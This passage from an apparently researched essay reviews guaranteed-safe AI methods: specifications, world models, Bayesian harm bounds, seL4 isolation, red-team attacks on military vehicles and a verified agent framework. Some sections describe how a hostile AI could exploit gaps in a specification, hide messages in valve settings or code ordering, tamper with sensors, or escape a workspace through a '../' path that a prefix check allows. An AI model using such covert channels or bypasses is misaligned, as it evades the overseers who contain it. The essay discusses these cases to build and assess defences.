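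Hiding the code from the model that writes the specification prevents it from copying bugs, but also makes the proof harder. For correct programs, the proof succeeded 23% of the time when models saw only the code, and 9% when they saw only the requirement and the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output).

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, cite two similar cases in which AI-written formal text was often valid but did not match its source. One AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, of which 89.5% compiled but only 60.5% were faithful. In another benchmark, AI-written models of real software scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. Proof success rates are therefore weak evidence that a specification matches what people intended. *Learning-Infused Formal Reasoning* (Beg, O'Donoghue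 and Monahan, 2026) reports that AI-written annotations for C programs verified at rates of 83–95%, but a vacuous annotation would also verify.

### Systems that nobody can specify

All these benchmarks assume that a correct specification exists. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, Galois argues that most real systems don't have one. Galois does formal verification for clients, so it has no obvious motive to say this.

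The article divides hard projects into those that are merely expensive and those that nobody knows how to begin. A verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, would be expensive, but researchers have already verified another compiler. Nobody knows how to begin a verified web browser, because nobody can state precisely what a browser should do. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are the famous successes of formal verification, but Galois considers them a small and unrepresentative niche, with clear boundaries, tidy mathematics and users who agree on what the system is for.

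PDF has been hard to specify formally, even though it has a maintained standard and many implementations. Users blame the reader program when a file fails to open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. Galois could not classify most of the PDFs in a large collection as good or bad. It spent several years writing a formal specification with the association that maintains the standard, but the result neither matched how real PDF readers behave nor captured how the team thought they should behave.

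Making proofs easier to produce would not help turn human requirements into a formal specification. Galois expects AI to make proofs abundant, but writes that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," so it expects people to get stuck once they have verified every compiler and microkernel.

I find this argument convincing for complete specifications but much weaker against partial ones. For example, as the article notes, Rust's compiler guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language has no memory errors, whatever else the program does. A browser could have that guarantee even if nobody can fully specify what a browser should do.

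### Does a theorem rule out a specification of harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a more radical claim: a complete specification of harm is impossible in principle. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful and S the specification's verdict. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young claims that for any concept defined outside the specification, if H(O) is above zero, then:

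I(O; S) < H(O)

Some uncertainty about harm would then always remain. In a shorter paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young says this follows directly from the externality of O and from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source.

But the standard theorem only shows that I(O; S) cannot be greater than H(O). The two can be equal, because processing need not lose information. For example, whether the tank spills is a fact about the world, with entropy above zero if the tank sometimes spills and sometimes doesn't, yet a specification that tracks s gets every case right. The strict inequality must therefore come from the externality assumption, understood as the claim that no specification can fully settle the concept. That claim may well be true of harm, but the formula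 assumes it and doesn't prove it.

Even if Young is right, an incomplete specification can be safe. If half of an AI's possible actions are harmful, the uncertainty about whether an action is harmful, H(O), is 1 bit. A rule that blocks every harmful action and a random half of the harmless ones is safe, but its verdict provides only about 0.31 bits. A rule that blocks every harmless action and permits every harmful one provides the full bit, because its verdict reveals whether an action is harmful. Young proposes I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of how well an AI is aligned, which would give the second rule a perfect score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions.

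Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. They prove that for the result to stay above a safety threshold on average, the designer must supply at least D/p bits of information about what people value. Here p is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any single outcome. D grows as the result of maximising an arbitrary score falls further below the threshold.

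Suppose values run from −1 to 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary score leads to a value of about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits, and if p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 4 billion bits. That is half a gigabyte, which is little by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is far higher, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes, because describing even one safe outcome in full detail could take terabytes. Their basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, but an owner who objects to a spill of 2 units will also object to a spill of 3. A second theorem allows for groups of similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement is still prohibitive.

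The theorem is about a score that an agent maximises. A specification that only rules out actions doesn't have to rank every possible outcome, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem is still a reason to doubt that level 7 is achievable. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* gives another reason by proving that once there are enough objectives, or enough agents who must agree on them, no amount of computing power removes the overhead of reaching agreement.

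### Asking for less

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI mostly reply by specifying something easier than harm.

Engineers can specify the whole system instead of its parts, as Seshia and colleagues recommend for cars. For a tank, they only have to define a spill, not the correct inflow at each moment. This makes the specification shorter, but the world model then has to include how inflows cause spills.

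They can also use conservative conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The tank's owner could forbid any level above 90. This would prevent many spills that the exact rule allows when the drain fails, but it would leave a tenth of the tank's capacity unused. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much more sweeping condition, that the AI must have no incentive to influence the outside world. It is hard to see how an AI that met this condition strictly could run a power grid.

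Finally, they can settle for narrow properties. Dalrymple and colleagues list machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Young proposes a similar alternative, which is to physically limit a machine's speed, force and reach, whatever its software does. A limit on force is also a specification, and it is easy to state because it doesn't mention harm. Where a rule cannot avoid a vague term, some designs leave that term to appointed experts.

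These replies work well against Galois and Young, but they leave most of what people care about unproven. For example, a robot proven to obey its force limit can still give a patient the wrong medicine.

### The freedom that a specification leaves

A capable and hostile AI would look for harmful actions that a narrow specification permits, while a careless one might never stumble on them. For example, it could keep the tank empty and leave a building without water for its sprinklers. The owner can fix this by adding a minimum water level to the specification. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have found it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

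The AI can also use its freedom to send hidden messages. It could send three bits a minute through the tank's inflow, which adds up to 540 bytes a day, or roughly a paragraph of English. Code has far more room for messages. If a program contains ten functions whose order makes no difference to what it does, the AI can arrange them in 3,628,800 ways, enough to hide more than 21 bits.

Ammann proposes demanding a proof that the solution is the only correct one. This suits tasks where the answer is hard to find but unique, such as listing the prime factors of a large number in ascending order. For other tasks, engineers can themselves remove some of the freedom to choose between correct solutions. A simple program could put the functions in alphabetical order and rename the variables before anyone sees the code, but this would not remove messages hidden in the choice of algorithm.

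A specification can also restrict the flow of information directly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that specifications may include *hyperproperties*, which compare several runs of a system. For example, a hyperproperty can require two runs that differ only in a secret password to produce the same output. This prevents the AI from leaking the password, and engineers can enforce it by never giving the AI access to the password. The property doesn't stop the AI from sending a message it makes up itself.

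Another option is to limit how hard the AI optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, optimising even a score that contains very little information about human values can improve on the starting point if the agent stays close enough to its default behaviour. Staying close reduces the danger from gaps in the specification, but limits what the AI can achieve.

The objection is therefore much more serious for some uses than for others. Engineers can list all eight inflows and ask what an enemy would do with each, but they cannot do that for a ten-thousand-line program or a new drug, where people use AI because it is free to find something nobody has thought of.

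## Modelling a world that cannot be fully described

A verifier can check a requirement about spills, crashes or infections only if it has a model that predicts them. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the model must predict what would happen in the world if the AI produced a given output. It must also be detailed enough to express the safety specification. For a specification about collisions, the model needs the positions and speeds of the cars, but it can leave out details such as their colour. A coarser model usually makes the proof easier but the predictions less accurate.

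### Four ways to build a model

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, as scientists do for epidemics and particle collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach gives people the best understanding of a model's assumptions, but they doubt it will be enough for an AI that deals directly with human users, the economy or an ecosystem.

A language model could instead write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, which is code that makes random choices. Running it many times shows how likely each outcome is. A program about a delivery van might pick a travel time from past trips, close a road 5% of the time and report whether the van arrives late. People can read such a program and correct the 5% if it is wrong. Ammann wants AI to assist human modellers in this way but not replace them, because a mistaken or scheming AI could put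 errors into the model that every later proof would rely on.

Another option is to learn the model from data, ideally by keeping many candidate theories and giving each a probability. The most ambitious option is to start from the basic laws of physics and prove that the simplified model leaves nothing out. This would take immense computation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest reducing it by building the model in layers, just as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

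They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code.
- Level 1: the model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed.
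- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the causal models, which AI may have helped to write.
- Level 4: somebody has formally verified that the models are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the proof covers every possible world.

Level 5 suits requirements that don't depend on the surroundings, such as the rule that a program never opens a file outside one folder. A single system can use several levels, with strict models of its machinery and looser models of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Nobody derived the epidemic simulators from physics, so level 3 fits them better.

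### When a simplified model is sound

Level 4 requires an exact definition of a sound abstraction for things that change over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give one in a footnote. With a semicolon for "and then", it is:

f ; a ⪯ a ; g

- X is the set of detailed states, and ΔX is the set of probability distributions over them. The real dynamics, f : X → ΔX, give the probabilities of what comes next after each detailed state.
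- A is the set of simplified states, and g : A → ΔA gives the simplified dynamics in the same way.
- PA is the set of all subsets of A. The relation a : X → PA gives, for each detailed state, the simplified states that describe it.
- The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything that can happen on the left.

Suppose a heater warms a room by 4°C an hour. The detailed state is the exact temperature. The simplified state is a label: "cool" below 20°C, "warm" from 20°C and "hot" from 30°C. The left-hand side of the formula is the label for the room's actual temperature after an hour. The right-hand side is the result of running the simplified model from the room's initial label.

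A room at 27°C reaches 31°C, which is hot, so the simplified model must allow "warm" to become "hot". A room at 21°C reaches 25°C, so the model must also allow "warm" to stay "warm". An engineer who had measured only rooms near 21°C might write that warm rooms stay warm, and that model would be unsound. (The example needs g to return several possible outcomes. The footnote's g returns a single distribution, but the paper's formal definition of a world model allows a set of them.)

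If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps. So if the simplified model can never reach "hot", neither can the room. But the condition compares g with f, which is itself a mathematical description of the room, so somebody still has to know that f is right.

A model can be useful without being sound. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber on the bat, which the researchers approximated with three extra springs. The robot played well, but nobody has proved a limit on how far the springs' behaviour can differ from the rubber's.

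### When nobody knows the odds

A model can describe uncertainty with probabilities or with nondeterminism, and the choice matters most when modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose listing the possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

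Suppose a warehouse robot needs 1.5 seconds to stop. A probabilistic model might put the share of workers who keep out of its way at 99%, but that figure could change once the workers learn that the robot always brakes. A nondeterministic model might specify only that a worker can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot then has to start braking whenever a worker is within 3 metres of its path, and the proof doesn't require predicting what the worker will do.

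This makes the robot so cautious that it would hardly move in a crowded aisle. The limit of 2 metres per second is also an assumption, and a running worker would exceed it. Raising it to 8 metres per second would cover most running workers, but the robot would then have to brake for anyone within 12 metres.

### How small errors add up

Any model might still be wrong. Under the bound from Dalrymple and colleagues described earlier, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the safety guarantee holds in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.905 after 100 steps and 0.368 after 1,000.

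The multiplication is valid if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is 0.9 after 100 steps and zero after 1,000. The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every model error as a safety failure, even though many would do no harm.

Engineers could estimate ε by running a process for a long time and comparing it with the model. To be 99% sure of safety over n steps, they need ε to be about 0.01/n. To show with 95% confidence that ε is that low, they would have to observe roughly 300n steps without an error. For a system that runs for a year, this means about 300 years of observation. A factory with hundreds of identical machines might collect that much data, but nobody could do so for a new kind of AI in a new setting.

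The record must also come from the situations that the AI will enter. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has learned its way around a warehouse by using the main corridor. Its model wrongly predicts that a rarely used shortcut is free of forklifts, and the robot takes the shortcut because the predicted reward is high. An ε measured in the corridor does not apply to the shortcut, and an AI that searches for rewards will tend to find places where the model is too optimistic.

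### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

A system can keep many theories of the world and act cautiously given all of them, instead of estimating how often one model fails. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. If the committee always goes by its most worried member, it will never underestimate the risk. But one far-fetched theory could then block every action, so Bengio and colleagues also consider how plausible each theory is.

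They do this with Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Here τ is a theory and D is the data. The *prior* P(τ) is the theory's probability before anyone sees the data, P(D | τ) measures how well the theory predicts the data, and the *posterior* P(τ | D) is its probability afterwards.

Suppose three theories start out equally probable, and the data then give them posteriors of 70%, 25% and 5%. Under these theories, the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 20% and 90% respectively. The simplest rule multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted chance of harm, picks the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. The products are 0.07%, 5% and 4.5%, so the bound is the second theory's 20%.

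Bengio and colleagues prove that this bound will eventually become correct and stay correct if the observations are independent draws from a fixed source and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The result can't be used to determine when the bound has become correct. If the third theory is true, the rule's current estimate of the harm is too low by a factor of 4.5.

An agent's actions influence what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The bound is the highest harm prediction among the theories they keep. It holds at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that:

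α < δ × P(τ*)

where P(τ*) is the prior of the true theory. In the example this prior is one third, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.017. The third theory has a share of 5%, so it stays in, and the bound rises to 90%.

The weak point is P(τ*), because nobody knows which theory is true or what its prior is. If that prior is one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, and the set may then include many strange theories that predict harm from almost anything. If the true theory is missing from the list, its prior is zero and no α is small enough.

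Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a game with ten options whose average payoffs the player has to learn. Any payoff above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. There were only 1,024 possible theories, and the true one was always among them. With α near 0, the guardrail refused almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it refused very little, and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' harm predictions. The stronger theorem therefore brought no clear practical gain, even in a game that met its main condition.

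The game also showed how accepted risks accumulate. When a guardrail was given the true odds and allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, the player still died often. Twenty-five actions at 10% each would kill the player 93% of the time.

Keeping several theories does help with the difficult problem of sensor tampering. As long as the sensor works, "harm occurred" and "the sensor recorded harm" predict the same data, so no amount of that data can separate them. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the set. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering with the sensor as harmful, the guardrail has a reason to block the first attempt to tamper.

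### Scientist AI

Bengio's larger plan is to train a neural network to do this kind of reasoning about the whole world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that generates causal theories to explain data and uses them to answer questions, outputting only probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a long-term plan to train the Scientist AI from scratch, possibly with GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to propose theories in proportion to their posterior probability. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists.

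Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* how they hope to keep such a system from developing goals. They would first rewrite the training data so that "this drug is safe" becomes "this author wrote, on this date, that the drug is safe". The network then has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe, by weighing the evidence instead of imitating the author. So far they have set out requirements for this rewriting step but no finished algorithm.

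They would also never reward the network for what happens after people use its predictions, a condition they call *consequence invariance*. A forecast that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure. A network rewarded when its forecasts came true could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Training on a fixed set of past data removes that incentive.

A guardrail then uses the network to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer. This assumes that giving no answer is safe, which would not be true for a fire alarm.

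The main theorem is:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised networks by their training loss, which measures how far each is from the ideal posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. The proof is only a few lines long. The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

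They use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why R might be small. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of networks make any particular error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but this estimate depends on it almost entirely. A network that consistently underrates the risk of slow manipulation could make all 10,000 errors because of one blind spot, and blind spots are common in neural networks. The fraction might then be much closer to 1%.

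The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what is true. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not human misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

There is little experimental evidence so far. LawZero's research page lists a study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, in which researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at one sentence and asked them to identify that sentence. The models often did so with perfect accuracy. The study may help to show whether a model can tell that it is being trained, but it doesn't test the Scientist AI. The page gives no measurements from a trained Scientist AI, and in November 2026 Be Giant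 described the system as still being built. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, says that Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that it would be that sound in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter.

### Verifying a model while the agent learns it

LawZero's design trains the predictor on a fixed set of data, but a robot in a changing warehouse has to keep learning. Delgrange proposes continuously verifying the robot's world model as it learns. The agent would learn a simplified model of its surroundings, and a verifier would check the agent's policy against that model and report how reliable the model is in each area. In the shortcut example, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it.

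One ingredient is *safe policy improvement*. The agent keeps every world model consistent with its data and changes its policy only if the new policy is provably at least as good under all of them. This works for small problems with a fixed dataset. Delgrange says recent work extends the theory to deep learning but still lacks a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

For unfamiliar situations, Delgrange suggests a loop between a language model and a verifier. If a corridor is blocked, the language model writes a new model of the warehouse as a program in a formal language, and the verifier checks it against the specification and returns any counterexamples. The language model revises the program, the robot tries the resulting plan, and its observations feed into the next round.

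Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and reports no new experiments. The verifier checks the program against the specification, not against the warehouse, so only the robot's observations can reveal that a program has left out the forklifts, and by then the robot may be in the shortcut. Existing estimates of a model's error tend to be too cautious, and they often assume that the agent has already explored everywhere or that the data will not change. Delgrange's proposal would make it clearer where a learned model is unreliable, which improves on a single ε for the whole building.

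### Can anyone model biology?

Dickson's main objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a proof could start. He points out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, even though companies have invested heavily in these cars and lives depend on them.

Dalrymple, Omohundro and colleagues had already argued that the known laws of physics are completely accurate in some domains. The effects of quantum gravity, for instance, seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. A specification can require the system to stay in those domains. This answers the claim that we lack the rules, but the rules are still hard to apply. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and Dickson notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

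Ammann's reply is stronger because it avoids the simulation. She argues that a model has to be accurate but not exact. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus is harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that her wider plan for biosecurity is beyond current capabilities.

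Ammann is right that this question is far smaller than simulating a body. But somebody has to establish the biological rule "no entry, no harm", and it covers only viruses, while a DNA sequence can also code for a toxin. Ammann has the stronger argument on viruses, but Dickson's doubt about proving arbitrary DNA harmless still stands.

Dickson's second objection is that even perfect rules are useless without data about the starting state of the particular body or brain. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require more than a million petabytes.

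Ammann answers that only a deterministic model needs complete data. This is correct, since an engineer can calculate limits on the water level in a tank without knowing where each molecule is. However, the limits must be based on some knowledge of the system, and in biology they may be too wide to be useful. Some people have fatal reactions to penicillin, so no dose could be approved using a model that allows for any patient's sensitivity.

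Dalrymple and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this problem in a footnote. They say that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Researchers have to infer those facts from data and account for uncertainty, so for toxicity a level 4 model still depends on the same kind of evidence as ordinary medicine.

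Finally, Dickson argues that any guarantee will cover only a rough approximation of the world, and only for a short time. Ammann accepts that guarantees are about a model but thinks they can be valuable even if they hold only briefly. Operators could run a system for a limited period, monitor it to detect whether the model has failed, and shut it down unless a new proof succeeds. She also says the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but is a poor fit for chatbots. She thereby concedes much of what Dickson wanted to establish. The remaining dispute is about how much danger a collection of such narrow systems could prevent.

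### The challenge of human psychology

Ammann writes that the approach is meant for AI systems capable enough to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her article asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible at all.

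That claim is too broad. The limit on a worker's walking speed is useful because bodies have physical limits that people can measure. Nobody knows of a similar limit on what a message can persuade someone to do. The only clearly sound model allows any reader to do anything after reading any message, and a verifier using it would have to reject every message to a person who could cause serious harm.

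A weaker model might include the assumption that no message of under a hundred words can persuade an engineer to disable a safety system. Researchers could test this on thousands of engineers, but only with messages that people or existing AI systems can write, whereas the proof would have to cover messages from a more persuasive AI. Until someone finds a better model, designers can limit what the AI can say to people, for instance by letting it send only a valve setting that a machine checks and carries out.

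## Proving the software around an AI for every output it could give

If an AI can send only a valve setting, safety depends on the software that receives it. That software must respond correctly to every possible setting, and the AI must have no other way to reach the valve. Engineers had already used seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, to work on this problem for ordinary programs they didn't trust.

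### A kernel proved for every program

A kernel, the core of an operating system, has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that handles only essentials, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory or a message channel only if it holds a *capability*, a token managed by the kernel that identifies the memory or channel and specifies what the holder may do with it.

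The refinement proof between seL4's C code and its high-level description holds for every program that runs on the kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, state the theorem like this:

M_A(u) ⊑ M_C(u), for every user program u

Here M_C(u) is a machine running the program u on the C kernel, and M_A(u) is the same machine with the kernel's description in place of its C code. The symbol ⊑ means that the machine on the left permits everything the machine on the right can do. The theorem assumes nothing about u, which could be a text editor, a virus or a language model.

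Later proofs build on this one to establish isolation. A program cannot change data unless the system's access policy allows it, and in a suitably configured system it cannot get information about other programs without permission. The second result doesn't cover leaks through timing, such as a program that signals a 1 by keeping the processor busy. seL4's *Verification* page recommends the kernel for running critical applications alongside untrusted ones.

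These proofs took far more work than the kernel itself. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the original proof took about 20, including 9 for tools and libraries that other projects can reuse. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the 200,000 lines of proof would fill about 3,500 pages. Ordinary use had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest, and verification revealed another 144. Many were simple mistakes such as typos, but they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole.

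Changing verified code can also take a lot of work. When the team added a single-use capability for replying to messages, it changed less than 5% of the code but spent about a person-year redoing the proof, because the new feature broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on.

Klein and colleagues put the total effort for the proofs specific to seL4 at 18 person-years. With another 2 person-years for development, seL4 took about 3.3 times the effort of a similar microkernel built without proofs. But a new system can reuse the proofs, and if its security depends only on keeping components apart, the additional proof work takes weeks.

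### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the results in *The HACMS program*. All three managed the programme, so they are not neutral, but the test was demanding. A red team of professional hackers had six weeks with each vehicle and full access to its source code and design documents. The programme excluded attacks that required physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct.

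The red team broke into the original vehicles. It connected to a quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. It also gained access to the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without pilots, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which handles the camera and communicates with the ground. Boeing's engineers first moved all the mission software into a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer running on seL4. This added no security, because the camera software and the critical software still shared one virtual machine. The engineers then split the software into separate components with narrow channels between them and rewrote the critical ones in a safer programming language. The camera software stayed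 on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine and could affect the rest of the system only by sending messages to a trusted component.

The red team then received administrator rights on the Linux part, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. After six weeks, the team had neither broken out nor disrupted the flight of either vehicle. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flying kept working.

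In February 2017 the helicopter flew a course around hills in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely and the safety pilot never touched the controls. DARPA says two test pilots were on board for the final attack. In later work, Collins Aerospace (2025) reports an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software for air vehicles.

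The flight tests are strong evidence that the design works, but another team or a longer attack might have found a way in. The theorems cover the kernel and its configuration, while the argument that an attacker therefore cannot affect the flight was informal. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their tools don't yet provide an overall proof of system security.

Isolation also does not check the content of messages. A compromised camera could still send false data to the component that manages the mission, so that component had to check the data. An AI agent poses the same problem on a larger scale, because its messages are requests to do things.

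### Replacing the AI with an unknown

Kumar's *Verification & Containment* (2019) presented early work on a machine-code box around an AI that only answers questions. Moon and Varshney apply the idea to agents by verifying the *agentic framework*, the software that carries out a model's outputs as actions such as reading a file or calling a tool.

The Dafny code treats the AI as a procedure without a body, which may return any Action. Verification researchers call this a *havoc* assumption. The proof must hold for every sequence of actions, including the most harmful one.

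A language model produces text, so a small program has to turn the text into an Action. If this program misreads the text, the proof still holds, because it covers every Action the program could produce. But the program must not do anything else with the text, such as run it as code.

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a *labelled transition system*:

T = (S, A, E, s⁰, →)

- S is the set of states the framework can be in.
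- A is the set of actions the AI can request.
- E is the set of *boundary events*, which are the framework's effects on the outside world. It includes an event in which nothing happens.
- s⁰ is the starting state.
- The arrow → gives the possible steps. A step from s to s′ with action a and event e means that if the AI requests a in state s, the framework may produce e and move to s′.

Every state must have at least one possible step for every action, so the framework has a defined response to every request the AI can send.

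The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that is true or false for each step. It can depend on what the AI requested, what the framework did, and the states before and after. It can therefore express rules such as "no more than three payments a day", which a check on a single request could not enforce without a record of earlier payments.

### The refinement conditions and the theorem

There are two transition systems, a simple model M that serves as the specification and a detailed implementation I. Each has its own policy, Π_M or Π_I. A relation R pairs the states of M with those of I, and a relation Q pairs their events. The implementation refines the model if three conditions hold:

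- R1: The two starting states are paired.
- R2: Whenever two states are paired and the implementation takes a step, the model can take a step with the same action. The events of the two steps are paired, and so are the resulting states.
- R3: For every such pair of steps, if the model's step satisfies Π_M, then the implementation's step satisfies Π_I.

Without R3, a proof could succeed by pairing a dangerous event in the implementation with a harmless one in the model. Suppose the implementation reads a forbidden file and Q pairs that event with "nothing happens" in the model. The model's step satisfies its policy but the implementation's step does not, so R3 fails.

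By the soundness theorem, if every step of the model satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions, and the implementation refines the model, then every step of the implementation satisfies Π_I, regardless of what chooses the actions.

The proof works for any AI and any run of the implementation. By R1, the model and the implementation start in paired states. When the AI requests its first action, the implementation takes a step, and by R2 the model has a matching step with the same action. The new states are also paired, so the same reasoning applies to each later action. This builds a run of the model with exactly the actions the AI chose. The model is safe for every sequence of actions, so each step of this run satisfies Π_M. By R3, each step of the implementation then satisfies Π_I.

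The proof treats the AI only as a source of actions. The AI may react to earlier results, plan far ahead or choose at random, but each run still produces some sequence of actions, and the proof covers every possible sequence. The general theorem is short, and most of the work is in showing that a particular framework meets the theorem's conditions.

### One action allowed and one refused

Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow. A PocketFlow program is a graph of nodes. Each node does one job and then outputs an action that determines which node runs next. They verified the loop that carries out these actions. Its interface has four kinds of action, and its policy consists of the rules mentioned earlier on file paths, approved tools and the number of steps.

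Suppose the workspace is /work/, the approved tools are a calculator and a web search, and the agent has steps left. The agent outputs a request to read /work/notes.txt. The path begins with /work/, so the framework produces a read event and adds the path to its record of files read. The model can take a matching step because its specification permits reads in the workspace. The records still match, and the policy holds.

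The agent then asks to read /home/keys.txt. The framework refuses and produces the event in which nothing happens, so the record of files read stays the same. The model also does nothing, so it still matches the framework. The policy holds again because it restricts what the framework does, whatever the AI asks for.

A third request shows why people still have to read the policy. The path /work/../home/keys.txt begins with /work/, but the two dots take it out of the workspace to the same forbidden file. Moon and Varshney's lemma requires only that StartsWith(path, workspace_root) be true for every path in the record. If StartsWith compares text, as its name suggests, the theorem permits this read, and the key file would be exposed even though the proof is correct. Other software could resolve the dots before the check, but the lemma doesn't require it.

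Dafny compiles the verified loop to Python. Moon and Varshney ran the Python code on sequences that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The theorem covers a mathematical description of the loop that leaves out timing and concurrency (several things happening at once). A developer also has to run the compiled loop to benefit from the proof, since the proof does not cover the original PocketFlow code.

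### An experiment in writing the specification

Writing the model, the policy and the proof by hand would take a lot of skilled work. Moon and Varshney automated this work with a seven-phase pipeline in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs.

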